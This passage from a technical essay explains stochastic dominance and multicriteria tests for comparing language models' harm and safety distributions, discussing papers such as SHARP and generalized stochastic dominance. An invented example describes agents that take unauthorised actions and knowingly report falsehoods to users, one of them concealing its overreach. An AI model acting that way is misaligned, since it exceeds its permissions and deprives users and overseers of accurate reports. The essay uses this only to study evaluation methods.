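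Second-order dominance ranks them by assuming that the judge is risk-averse, so that each further unit of harm is at least as bad as the one before. A second-order dominates B if its expected harm above every threshold is no higher:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(H_A - t)_+\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[(H_B - t)_+\big] \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Actuaries call this the stop-loss order, after insurance that pays only the part of a loss above a threshold. In *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024) mention that risk theorists call it the "risk-seeking" rule. That name assumes that larger outcomes are gains. For harms, the same inequality describes a cautious judge.

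The expected amount by which harm exceeds a threshold $t$ is $0.10\,(1-t)$ for X when $t \le 1$, and $0.01\,(10-t)$ for Y when $t \le 10$. At higher thresholds it is zero for each model.

| Threshold | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

X's expected harm above a threshold is never higher than Y's, and it is lower at every threshold between 0 and 10, so X second-order dominates Y. Every risk-averse judge who prefers less harm must accept X over Y. Checking every threshold is enough because any badness function whose slope starts non-negative and never falls is a sum of a straight line and terms of the form $(h-t)_+$, all with non-negative weights. For example, a judge who squares the size of each harm gets an expected badness of 0.1 for X and 1 for Y. A judge who takes square roots gets 0.1 and about 0.03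 and prefers Y, but that judge is not risk-averse.

An equivalent test uses tail averages. For every share $p$, the average harm over the worst $p$ of outputs must be no higher for A than for B. (This average is known in finance as the conditional value at risk.) Over the worst 1% of outputs, X averages 1 and Y averages 10. Over the worst 5%, X averages 1 and Y averages 2. From 10% upwards, their averages are equal.

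The tail average over all outputs is the mean, so a model with a higher mean harm can never second-order dominate one with a lower mean. If Y's failures fell from 1% of cases to 0.9%, its mean would be 0.09 and the two models would be incomparable, even though Y's worst harm would still be ten times X's.

If the evaluator assigns harm sizes of 1, 10 and 100 to minor, serious and severe answers, B second-order dominates A on harmful compliance. B's average harm per request is 0.147, compared with 0.47 for A, and B's average harm in excess of the thresholds of 1 and 10 is also lower. A dominated B on the four failure rates, but it no longer does when this one criterion measures severity instead of frequency.

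Published means and tail averages can rule out second-order dominance without the full distributions. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored the answers of 11 models to 901 socially sensitive prompts and reported each model's mean risk over all prompts and over the worst 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower overall mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher tail average (3.782 against 3.499), so neither model dominates the other.

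*SHARP* presents this as a pattern that recurs across the models, but only one of the 55 pairs shows it. *SHARP* also claims that models with similar average risk differ more than twofold in the tail. In its main results, though, whenever two models' tail averages differ by more than a factor of two, their means differ by an even larger factor. Comparing means can miss differences in the tail, as it does for X and Y, but these 11 models are weak evidence that this happens often.

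### Putting numbers on severity

First-order dominance requires only an agreed order of harms, from minor to severe, but second-order dominance adds and averages harms, so it requires numbers. Suppose we know that Y's failures are worse than X's by a factor $s$, but we don't know $s$. X second-order dominates Y only if $s$ is at least 10. At $s = 5$, Y's mean harm is half of X's, and the two are incomparable. An evaluator who reports a second-order result therefore has to defend a claim such as "one working recipe for explosives is at least as bad as ten defamatory answers".

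The figures in *SHARP* show that the choice of scale can change which model has the worse tail average. Abhishek and colleagues give each answer a harm score between 0 and 1, then convert the scores to a logarithmic scale because the highest ones are crowded together near 1. The conversion never changes which of two answers is worse. But Gemini 2.5 Pro has a worse tail average than Qwen3 235B on the original scale (0.971 against 0.967) and a better one on the logarithmic scale (3.868 against 3.895). The gaps are tiny, and each average rests on only about 45 prompts, so the reversal is useful mainly as an illustration.

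The paper treats only the order of its risk scores as meaningful, so first-order dominance would suit them better than tail averages. Three language models assigned the underlying grades, and two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models evaluated.

### Estimating the severe end

Two models may differ most in outputs that almost never appear in ordinary tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs from a "safe" model are often rare but would still occur at the scale of real deployment. Its method uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model to estimate how often the original would produce the worst outputs. This requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models.

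*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead raises the severity threshold in steps. For three levels $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$,

$$P(H \ge t_3) = P(H \ge t_1)\; P(H \ge t_2 \mid H \ge t_1)\; P(H \ge t_3 \mid H \ge t_2).$$

If each factor is 5%, the evaluator never has to estimate a probability smaller than 5% to get a result of one in 8,000. A first-order comparison needs probabilities this small at high levels of harm. However, errors in the factors multiply, and the result holds only for the distribution of prompts the evaluator chose.

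No amount of sampling can prove strict stochastic dominance over a continuous range of harm. Baíllo and colleagues explain that distributions that satisfy dominance generally have others arbitrarily close to them that violate it. Moving a tiny share of A's outputs to a very high level of harm would break dominance, and a finite sample might miss all of those outputs. When harm is graded in a few severity levels, an evaluator can set a non-inferiority margin at each level and require A to pass every test. For continuous scores, statisticians usually relax the definition of dominance.

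### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy introduced almost stochastic dominance in 2002 for pairs that break the rule only slightly. At first order, the violation ratio of A's claim to dominate B is

$$\varepsilon(A,B) = \frac{\int \big(P(H_A > t) - P(H_B > t)\big)_+ \, dt}{\int \big|P(H_A > t) - P(H_B > t)\big| \, dt}.$$

The ratio divides the area where A is worse by the whole area between the two curves. A ratio of 0 means A dominates, and a ratio of 1 means B does. The evaluator chooses a cut-off and accepts A if the ratio does not exceed it. The original definition, which *Almost Dominance* (2023) restates, requires a cut-off below one half. The ratios for A over B and for B over A add up to one, so a cut-off of one half would always rank at least one model over the other.

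A's mean harm minus B's equals the area where A is worse minus the area where A is better. A's ratio is therefore below one half exactly when A has the lower mean harm, so a cut-off close to one half makes the first-order test nearly a comparison of means.

A small cut-off makes the test stricter, but it still excludes some judges. *Generalized Families of Fractional Stochastic Dominance* (2023) limits the judges to those whose badness function has a steepest slope at most $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times its gentlest, where $\varepsilon$ is the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.05, a unit of harm at one point on the scale can count at most 19 times as much as a unit at another.

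In finance this excludes some odd preferences, which Baíllo and colleagues call "extreme or pathological". In AI safety it can exclude the preferences of the people who worry most about catastrophes. Suppose model V causes harm of size 1 in 5% of cases and harm of size 100 in 0.01%, while model W causes harm of size 1 in 25% of cases and never anything worse. V's violation ratio is 0.047, so V almost dominates W at the 0.05 cut-off. Someone who thinks the larger harm is 3,000 times as bad as the smaller one would still choose W, and that view isn't absurd if the larger harm is a death and the smaller an insult.

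The violation ratio also depends on the severity scale even at first order, because it measures areas along that scale. Del Barrio and colleagues prefer indices that stay the same under any rescaling. One is the share of ranks at which the order fails, which Francis Galton used in 1876. This index ignores the size of each violation, which reverses the answer for X and Y. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the violation ratio that squares the gaps between quantiles, which gives large harms more weight. The middle row of the table below uses this version.

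| Measure of violation | X's claim to dominate | Y's claim to dominate | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area between the curves | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| Squared gaps between quantiles | 0.1 | 0.9 | X |
| Share of ranks out of order | 0.09 | 0.01 | Y |

All three measures are reasonable ways to relax the same rule, so evaluators should name the one they use and fix the cut-off before seeing the results.

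### An early application to language models

Nitsure and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, used these tests to rank language models on several metrics at once. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Score every output on each metric, with higher scores better, and replace each score with its percentile among the outputs of all the models.
2. Combine an output's percentiles $u_1, \dots, u_N$ into one number, the weighted geometric mean $u_1^{\lambda_1} \cdots u_N^{\lambda_N}$. The paper calls this a metrics portfolio.
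3. Calculate the first- or second-order violation ratio for every pair of models, and average each model's ratios over all its opponents. The model with the lower average is ahead, which the paper calls relative stochastic dominance.
4. Estimate the sampling error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples with replacement from the existing outputs (1,000 times here), and test every pair with a correction for the number of pairs.
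5. Rank the models by their number of wins, a form of Borda count.

The first step makes metrics with different units comparable, but it discards how large the differences are. An output at the bottom percentile may be slightly or vastly worse than the next one. The second-order test therefore reflects aversion to low percentiles rather than to severe harm. The second step reintroduces the weights that dominance was meant to avoid.

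The first experiment compared how well 12 models followed instructions, using eight automatic metrics and 5,000 test samples. Open Assistant came first under every method. Flan-T5's place varied most:

| Ranking method | Flan-T5's place among 12 |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate on each metric, then combined | 5 |
| Mean win rate on the portfolio | 6 |
| Relative first order on each metric, then combined | 8 |
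| Relative first order on the portfolio | 11 |
| Relative second order, on the portfolio or on each metric | 12 |

Mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM have used, counts how often a model beats the others and ignores the margins, so a model can score well with many narrow wins despite some terrible outputs. The paper attributes Flan-T5's middling place to this and therefore warns against mean win rate. ChatGPT's comparisons of the answers support the low placing, ranking Flan-T5 12th at first order and 11th at second. Flan-T5's eighth place under one of the first-order methods shows that the choice of aggregation also mattered.

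The second experiment measured toxicity. Five models completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, ten times each, which gave about 200,000 completions per model. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored them on six metrics, including insults and threats. These are the second-order portfolio rankings when the classifier read the prompt and completion together (1 is least toxic):

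| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | MPT 30B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-toxic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Falcon ranks last on each kind of prompt but second, ahead of Llama 2 70B, on the combined set. True dominance can't reverse like this if the models receive the same mix of prompts, because a model's tail probabilities on the combined set are averages of those on each kind. The same goes for expected harm above a threshold. At least one of these three rankings therefore doesn't reflect dominance. The paper's remark that larger Llama models are more toxic rests on the combined set, but the largest one ranks first on toxic prompts.

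### How the ranking became complete

Dominance would have left some of these models unranked. Averaging the violation ratios gives each model a single number, so all of them can be ranked. The paper notes that with only two models, the relative test is the same as almost dominance with a cut-off of one half, which always produces a winner or a tie.

The average also depends on which other models are in the comparison. When the squared first-order ratio is applied to the harm sizes of X and Y, X is ahead because its ratio is lower, at 0.1 against 0.9. Suppose Y's developer then enters ten slightly worse variants of Y, each causing harm of size 10 in 1.1% of cases. Y dominates all ten, so its ratio against each is 0, while X's ratio against each is 0.09. Y's average falls to 0.082 and X's to 0.092, which puts Y ahead even though neither model has changed.

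*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that when classifiers are compared by average rank, adding new ones can change the order of those already there. It recommends avoiding aggregation unless the problem itself supplies a natural way to do it. For safety comparisons, a Borda count also has the drawback that a pair without a significant difference adds no win to either side, so the final ranking can't distinguish an unresolved pair from an incomparable one.

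Nitsure and colleagues also ran tests with fixed cut-offs of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, but they turned those results into complete rankings too. For a safety comparison, the pairwise results before steps 3 and 5 would be more useful, because they show which conclusions hold without violations and which need a lenient cut-off.

### Later work

Part of the same group later developed a test for joint distributions over several metrics, in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024). Others have applied first-order dominance to training. Safe RLHF, a method that trains models on human preferences, uses a separate model to score how harmful each answer is and limits the average score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with a constraint that pushes the whole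 distribution of harm scores below that of a reference model. Developers can put extra weight on the upper quantiles to target the worst answers. The resulting models gave less harmful answers than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, and remained competitive on helpfulness.

The constraint encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it. It adds up the quantiles at which the new model improves on the reference and requires the total to reach a minimum, so a large improvement at some quantiles could offset a deterioration at others. A developer who wanted to claim dominance would still have to test the finished model.

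None of these later studies uses first- or second-order tests to rank the severity distributions of current models. *SHARP*, which evaluates models as recent as Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes closest. It sorts models into tiers by whether the confidence intervals of their tail averages overlap, and it suggests that users may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable. But overlapping intervals leave open which of two models has the worse tail average, and two models with equal tail averages can differ at every other level of harm. The researchers have a score for every model on every prompt, so they could run the first-order comparison on the same data.

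## Dominance across several criteria and test sets at once

A severity distribution covers one criterion. An evaluator who compares agents on each criterion separately will miss how often different failures happen together. Suppose two agents, K and L, each carry out 1,000 tasks, and the evaluator checks every task for an unauthorised action and for a knowing falsehood in the agent's report to the user.

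| Agent | Neither | Falsehood only | Unauthorised action only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 930 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| L | 950 | 30 | 0 | 20 |

Both agents have a falsehood rate of 5% and an unauthorised-action rate of 2%, so their safety profiles are identical. Each oversteps its instructions in 20 tasks, but K reports honestly in all of them while L reports falsely, so L's user may never find out. However, L has 20 more tasks with neither problem. The choice therefore depends on whether someone cares more about avoiding concealment, which favours K, or about having fewer tasks go wrong, which favours L.

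### Increasing functions and pairings

Let $H_A$ now be the list of harms, one per criterion, from a randomly chosen task of model A. A dominates B in the multivariate first-order sense if

$$\mathbb{E}[v(H_A)] \le \mathbb{E}[v(H_B)] \quad \text{for every increasing } v,$$

where $v$ gives the badness of a whole list and never falls when one of the harms rises. These functions include judges who treat two failures in one task as far worse than two failures in separate tasks, and judges who think the opposite.

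An equivalent definition uses a coupling, or pairing, of outcomes. If both models did the same number of tasks, A dominates B when we can match each of A's outcomes with a different one of B's so that A is no worse on any criterion in any pair. The paired outcomes need not come from the same task. If such a pairing exists, $v$ is no higher for A in each pair, so its average is no higher either. The converse is a classical theorem.

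The pairing shows that K and L are incomparable. Their totals on each criterion are equal, so if K were no worse than L in every pair, the two would be equal in every pair and their rows in the table would be the same, but the rows differ. By the same argument, two models with equal rates on every yes-or-no criterion are incomparable whenever their failures overlap differently.

Lower rates on every criterion are therefore necessary for joint dominance but not sufficient. Suppose the evaluator scores models A and B from the invented example on the same 1,000 tasks for both criteria, and their rates of knowing falsehood and unauthorised action stay the same. Suppose also that all of A's unauthorised actions come with a falsehood and none of B's do.

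| Tasks out of 1,000 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | 50 | 60 |
| Unauthorised action | 10 | 20 |
| At least one of the two | 50 | 80 |
| Both | 10 | 0 |

A no longer dominates B, because B has no outcome bad enough to pair with A's ten double failures. If B also had ten double failures, the outcomes could be paired and A would dominate.

For two yes-or-no criteria, an evaluator only has to compare the four rows of this table. The number of such conditions grows very fast, to 18 for three criteria, 166 for four and 7,579 for five, so searching for a pairing directly is easier.

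Comparing models on each criterion separately loses nothing if the judge adds up the harm from each one. Adding seems reasonable for an insult and a needless refusal, but much less so when one failure hides another. A joint comparison requires a score on every criterion for every task, which most safety tables don't contain. HarmBench and XSTest use different prompts, so we can't tell from their two rates how a model's failures overlap.

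### A test based on optimal transport

Rioux and colleagues turn the search for a pairing into a statistical test. They use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Each pair of outcomes has a cost that depends on how much worse A is. If $x$ is A's list of harms and $y$ is B's, the cost is

$$c(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} h(x_i - y_i),$$

where $d$ is the number of criteria and $h(z)$ is positive when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, such as the square of the shortfall. (The paper scores quality, where higher is better, so its signs are the other way round.) A dominates B when the cheapest pairing costs nothing. To measure how far A falls short, the test divides this cost by the cost of the cheapest pairing when differences in both directions count:

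$$\varepsilon(A,B) = \frac{\min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i h(x_i-y_i)\big]}{\min_{\text{pairings}} \mathbb{E}\big[\sum_i h(x_i-y_i)+h(y_i-x_i)\big]}.$$

In the table for A and B, each of A's ten double failures is one failure worse than its best available partner, for a total of 10. When differences in both directions count, the smallest possible total across pairings is 40. A's violation ratio is therefore 10/40, or 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.75 for B's claim to dominate A. For K and L, the ratio is 0.5 in each direction.

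The plain version of this statistic needs too much data. Its error generally shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ outputs and $d$ criteria, so with nine criteria, halving the error takes 512 times as many outputs. It is also slow to compute, since 5,000 outputs per model give 25 million pairs. Rioux and colleagues therefore add an entropic penalty, which spreads each output's match over many of the other model's outputs. This smoothing makes the error shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and allows the use of the fast Sinkhorn algorithm. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the smoothed ratio approaches the plain one.

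However, a remark in the paper implies that the smoothed cost is zero only if every outcome of A is at least as good as every outcome of B. Even a model that dominates another will usually have a ratio above zero, so the evaluator must choose a cut-off, as with almost stochastic dominance on a single criterion.

In large samples, the sampling error in the ratio is roughly normal, but its spread depends on the unknown distributions, so the test estimates the spread by bootstrapping. At the 5% level, the test accepts A's claim only if the ratio is at least 1.645 standard errors below the cut-off. To rank many models, the procedure then averages ratios and counts wins as Nitsure and colleagues did, with the same drawbacks.

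The language-model experiment used the same 12 models and instruction-following test set as that earlier work, with nine text-quality metrics and samples of 100 to 5,000 outputs per model. The multivariate ranking agreed best with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgements. The earlier method, which first combines the metrics into one number, agreed slightly less well. A third method accounts for dependence between the metrics by estimating their joint distribution directly, but it needed far more data.

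Rioux and colleagues suggest that their test did best because it captures dependence between the metrics, but with the settings they used, it may have mostly compared the average on each metric. The experiment replaced $h$ with the smooth function $\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, with $\beta = 0.2$. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a shortfall of one unit then adds 0.105 to the cost, and a lead of one unit subtracts 0.095. A lead on one metric therefore nearly cancels a shortfall on another. If they cancelled exactly, the pairing would make no difference and only the averages would matter. A larger $\beta$ would bring the test closer to dominance. In any case, agreement with ChatGPT about text quality is weak evidence that the test would find concealed or compounded safety failures.

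### Combining ordinal and numerical criteria

Safety criteria often use different kinds of scale. A numerical scale, such as a failure rate, shows how far apart two models are, while grades such as minor, serious and severe give only an order. In 2023 Jansen and colleagues proposed generalized stochastic dominance (GSD), which uses both kinds together. They developed it for classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as spam and genuine mail.

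The input is a table with a row for each classifier and a column for each data set. Each cell contains a list of scores, one per criterion, with higher scores better. The analyst also marks each criterion as ordinal or numerical. A utility function $u$ then gives every list a value between 0 for the worst possible and 1 for the best, and it is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- A list that is at least as good on every criterion, and better on one, has a higher utility.
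- Suppose two steps each lead from one list to another that is at least as good on every criterion. If the first step improves every numerical criterion by at least as much as the second, it adds at least as much utility.

One classifier dominates another if its average utility over the data sets is at least as high as the other's for every admissible utility function $u$. When all the criteria are ordinal, the second condition no longer applies and the rule is multivariate first-order dominance, with data sets in place of tasks.

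Marking a criterion as numerical is a strong assumption. If every criterion is numerical and every possible list of scores is included, equal improvements must add equal utility wherever they start. The only admissible utility functions are then weighted averages, and dominance means having at least as good a mean on each criterion. A rise in a failure rate from 0% to 1% counts the same as a rise from 30% to 31%, and several small gains can make up for a disastrous result on one data set. An evaluator who rejects these consequences for some hazard should mark the criterion as ordinal and accept that fewer pairs of models will be comparable.

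There are infinitely many admissible functions, but only their values on the lists that occur in the table matter. A linear programme, which finds the lowest or highest value of a sum under linear constraints, treats those values as unknowns. To check whether classifier $C$ dominates $C'$, it solves

$$\min_{u} \; \sum_{\ell} u_\ell \,\big(\pi_C(\ell) - \pi_{C'}(\ell)\big),$$

where $\pi_C(\ell)$ is the share of data sets on which $C$ gets the list of scores $\ell$. This finds the admissible judge least favourable to $C$. If even that judge gives $C$ at least as high an average, the minimum is zero or more and $C$ dominates.

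By definition, the verdict on two classifiers doesn't depend on any third, which is an advantage over ranking by average rank, but on a finite table a third classifier can still affect the verdict. Suppose a single numerical criterion has only the scores 0, 0.3 and 1. An admissible judge can give 0.3 any value between 0 and 0.5. If a third classifier then scores 0.5, the judge must value 0.3 above 0.25. Such extra constraints can settle a pair that was undecided, but they can't undo a verdict already reached.

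The permutation test asks whether a result could have come from the luck of the data sets. With $s$ data sets it works as follows:

1. Pool the $2s$ lists of scores from the two classifiers.
2. Split the pool at random into two groups of $s$, many times, and solve the linear programme for each split.
3. Call the result significant at the 5% level if the real minimum is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

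A significant result is evidence of a difference in $C$'s favour, but the test doesn't limit the chance of declaring that $C$ dominates $C'$ when the two are incomparable. Ideally, the null hypothesis would be that $C$ does not dominate $C'$. Jansen and colleagues found that hypothesis too difficult to analyse, so they test the null hypothesis that $C'$ dominates $C$ and take identical performance as its extreme case.

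### Results on 16 data sets

Jansen and colleagues compared eight classifiers on 16 public data sets by accuracy, the area under the curve (how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) and the Brier score (how far its predicted probabilities are from the outcomes). They treated all three criteria as numerical. In this sample, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, dominated the other seven classifiers. Random forests and boosted stumps came next and were incomparable with each other. When the researchers treated the same scores as ordinal, only two of the 28 pairs were comparable, so most of the ranking depended on treating the scores as numerical.

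The method also has an optional threshold, which is the minimum difference in utility that every admissible judge must see between any two lists when one is better than the other. A higher threshold excludes more judges and makes more pairs comparable. Even at the highest feasible value, 0.0077, two pairs remained incomparable.

Raising the threshold from zero to 0.00001 left the order in the sample unchanged but made the test much more sensitive. At a threshold of zero, the minimum is exactly zero whenever one classifier dominates, so the test can't distinguish a clear lead from a narrow one. Only one pair was significant at that threshold, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. At 0.00001, 15 pairs were significant when tested individually, and the paper describes 11 as significant overall. A Bonferroni correction for all 56 ordered pairs is stricter, requiring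 the minimum from the real data to exceed 99.9% of those from shuffled data. Only four comparisons met this requirement, all against single decision trees.

### The GSD-front and how to test it

A developer may only want to know whether a new method is worth considering. For this, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, introduced the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates in the generalized sense. It is never larger than their version of the Pareto front, which excludes a classifier only if a single rival dominates it on every data set. The paper gives this example, with accuracy as a numerical criterion and training speed as an ordinal one:

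| Data set | Accuracy of C2 | Accuracy of C3 | Training speed of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | slow |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | fast |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | fast |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.75 | slow |

C2 and C3 each score higher on two of the four data sets, so both are in the Pareto front. But we can also pair C3's result on data set 1 with C2's on data set 4, C3's on data set 2 with C2's on data set 3, and so on. C3 scores higher in one of these pairs, 0.99 to 0.96, and ties in the other three, so it dominates C2, and C2 is not in the GSD-front.

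The pairing treats a score of 0.75 as equally bad on data set 1 and data set 4, which could be a serious mistake for safety tests. If data set 1 contained requests for insults and data set 4 requests for nerve agents, the method would treat C3's worst result, on nerve agents, as no worse than C2's poor result on insults.

To show that a classifier is in the GSD-front, the test must reject, for each rival, the hypothesis that the rival dominates the classifier. Because every rejection must succeed, each test can use the full 5% level, for the same reason that a joint non-inferiority claim needs no correction. A second version divides the level by the number of rivals and reports which rejections succeeded. It then places the classifier in the front of the smaller group made up of the classifier and those rivals.

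Jansen and colleagues tried this with seven classifiers on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public platform for machine-learning results. They treated accuracy as numerical, and training time and prediction time as ordinal because exact times depend on the computer. In the sample, single decision trees dominated four other classifiers, including support vector machines, and the remaining 17 pairs were incomparable. The GSD-front contained three classifiers, while the Pareto front contained all seven. The second version of the test placed support vector machines in the front of a group with four rivals, but not when the group included single decision trees or logistic regression.

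The paper also measures how far this result depends on the choice of data sets. It assumes that $k$ of the $s$ data sets come from an unknown, arbitrary source and repeats the test for the worst case under that assumption. The gap between the real statistic and a shuffled one must then exceed $2k/(s-k)$ to count as evidence. The result for support vector machines held with about 7 of the 80 data sets coming from such a source, which corresponds to a gap of 0.19.

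Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied the method to language models. They compared human continuations of 50 prompts with those of one model under five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing the next word. One criterion was an automatic quality score, treated as numerical. The other two were grades from 1 to 5 by two of the researchers, who did not know where each text came from. The finding that human text is in the GSD-front was statistically significant, but it holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts is contaminated.

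The human texts also had the best average on all three criteria, yet the paper claims only that no decoding strategy dominates them. In general, proving that a model is on the Pareto front shows only that some admissible judge might prefer it, not that it is as safe as its rivals.

### Keeping one partial order per test problem

GSD averages over data sets, so a reader can't see which data sets give conflicting results. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) avoids averaging. It compares optimisers, which are algorithms that search for the best settings, for instance when training a neural network. The comparison uses ordinary dominance on each test problem separately, so each problem produces its own partial order.

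The method describes the collection by calculating each order's depth, which is higher for more typical orders. A group of orders covers a given order if that order contains every relation that all members of the group share and only relations that at least one member has. Suppose one test set shows only that A dominates B and another shows only that A dominates D. Together they cover four orders, which contain both relations, only the first, only the second, or neither. The depth of an order is the weighted share of groups that cover it. The calculation leaves out groups that cover only their own members and groups that can be split into smaller ones that together cover the same orders.

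Rodemann and Blocher first compared three optimisers on eight training problems, using the lowest error within a time limit and the time needed to reach a target error as criteria. The most central order had a depth of 0.65, and the most outlying had a depth of 0.29. The outlying order came from training an older type of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser beat two methods designed to improve on it. The researchers suspect this is because the other seven problems use more modern networks, and they note that a designer interested only in those could drop the problem.

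In safety testing, dropping an outlier would usually be a mistake. If A ranks above B on four test sets but below it on a fifth, the fifth may reveal a hazard that the others miss. Here, depth is more useful for identifying which results need a closer look.

Checking for dominance can also expose an overstatement. One evolutionary algorithm did better than its rivals on all but two of 13 test problems, according to its developers. But on the most typical problem, as measured by depth, it was incomparable with two of the six rivals, so each of those two beat it on at least one criterion.

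The method is less informative when there are many models and few test problems. There are 19 possible partial orders of three models and 4,231 of five, so with larger groups nearly every problem produces a different order. For 11 optimisers on 21 problems, 20 of the 21 orders were distinct and depths ranged only from 0.11 to 0.21, so no order was typical. The calculation took about seven hours, compared with one second for three optimisers. Rodemann and Blocher also had to leave out three problems on which some optimisers tied on every criterion, because a partial order can't represent such ties.

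### What safety tests would need

None of these experiments compares models on safety. Both papers by Jansen and colleagues concern classifiers, *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* concerns optimisers, and the two language-model studies measure text quality. The same mathematics applies to safety comparisons, but its assumptions need checking.

GSD and the method of separate partial orders both need several scores from each test set, but many safety test sets provide only one. An evaluator could instead build a test set for each hazard, such as poisons or hacking, and measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and the worst severity grade on each one.

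GSD also needs scores that mean the same thing on every test set, as Jansen and colleagues stress. A 10% compliance rate on poisons is not equivalent to 10% on insults. The evaluator could convert both to a common scale of harm, but would have to judge how much worse one is than the other. Keeping a separate partial order for each hazard avoids that judgement but gives no overall comparison of the models.

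The statistical tests assume that the test sets are a random sample from a defined population. Jansen and colleagues doubt this even for classifier benchmarks, and Rodemann and Blocher say that test problems can hardly count as independent and identically distributed. The assumption is even weaker for safety, because nobody has a complete list of risks to sample from, and Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks test only risks that researchers already understood. The contamination check shows how many test sets could be unrepresentative before a result fails, but not how many actually are, and no data show how many hazards the test sets leave out.

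Safety suites are also small. Even if each of HELM Safety's five benchmarks provided several scores, the permutation test could split the ten lists for two models in only 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.4%. Comparing six models in both directions takes 30 tests, and a Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value below 0.17%, so no difference could be significant, however large. If one of the five benchmarks might be unrepresentative, the required gap would be 0.5, half the utility scale.

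An evaluator can get far more data by treating each prompt as a separate unit, as Garces Arias and colleagues did. A significant result then applies to prompts like those in the test and gives no evidence about hazards the prompts don't cover.

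## Weaker orders that settle more pairs, and what they assume

On the four original criteria, dominance leaves six of the ten pairs in the invented example unranked. Any rule that ranks these pairs must add an assumption beyond the scores, such as that no criterion matters more than five times as much as another. The calculations below treat the scores as exact again, so differences between the rules' rankings come only from their assumptions.

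### Bounded weights

Two incomparable models change places when the weights change, but some of the weightings that reverse their order are hard to defend, such as putting all the weight on knowing falsehood. An evaluator can exclude these by requiring a minimum weight $b$ for every criterion, with the weights adding up to one. A then ranks above C if every admissible weighting agrees, so that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\big(s_i(A)-s_i(C)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } w_i \ge b,\; \textstyle\sum_i w_i = 1.$$

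The evaluator needs to check only the corners of this set, where one criterion gets as much weight as possible and the others get the minimum. Every admissible weighting is an average of the corners, so the weighted difference between two models is the same average of the differences at the corners. If the difference is zero or negative at every corner, it is therefore zero or negative for every admissible weighting.

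A's rates differ from C's by 1, −4, 1 and −2 percentage points. The corner that suits C best puts the spare weight on harmful compliance (or on knowing falsehood, which gives the same result), and the weighted difference there is

$$b\,(1-4+1-2) + (1-4b)\times 1 = 1-8b.$$

A therefore ranks above C once every weight is at least 0.125. The same calculation for the other incomparable pairs gives:

| Pair | Model that ranks higher | Smallest minimum weight that settles the pair |
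|---|---|---|
| A, C | A | 0.125 |
| A, E | A | 0.167 |
| D, E | E | 0.167 |
| B, C | C | 0.222 |
| C, E | C | 0.233 |
| B, E | B | 0.238 |

With four criteria, a minimum weight of 0.125 each leaves at most 0.625 for any one of them, so a percentage point on one criterion counts at most five times as much as a point on another. To rank B above E, the evaluator has to assume that no criterion counts more than 1.2 times as much as any other, which is close to assuming equal weights.

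People may also agree on the order of importance without agreeing on any weights. Suppose they put unauthorised action first, followed by jailbreak success, harmful compliance and knowing falsehood. The corners are now the weightings that divide the weight equally among the first criterion alone, the first two, the first three or all four, so checking running totals is enough. In this order, A's differences from C are −2, −4, 1 and 1, with running totals of −2, −6, −5 and −4. None of the totals is positive, so A ranks above C under every weighting that respects the order. E also ranks above D, but the other four pairs stay unranked.

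Both versions assume that a lead on one criterion can offset a deficit on another at a fixed rate per percentage point. Someone who gives harmful compliance ten times the weight of each other criterion would choose C over A, but the minimum of 0.125 excludes those weights. The minimum also depends on the units. If the evaluator counts unauthorised actions per thousand tasks instead of per hundred, a minimum of 0.04 is enough to put A above C.

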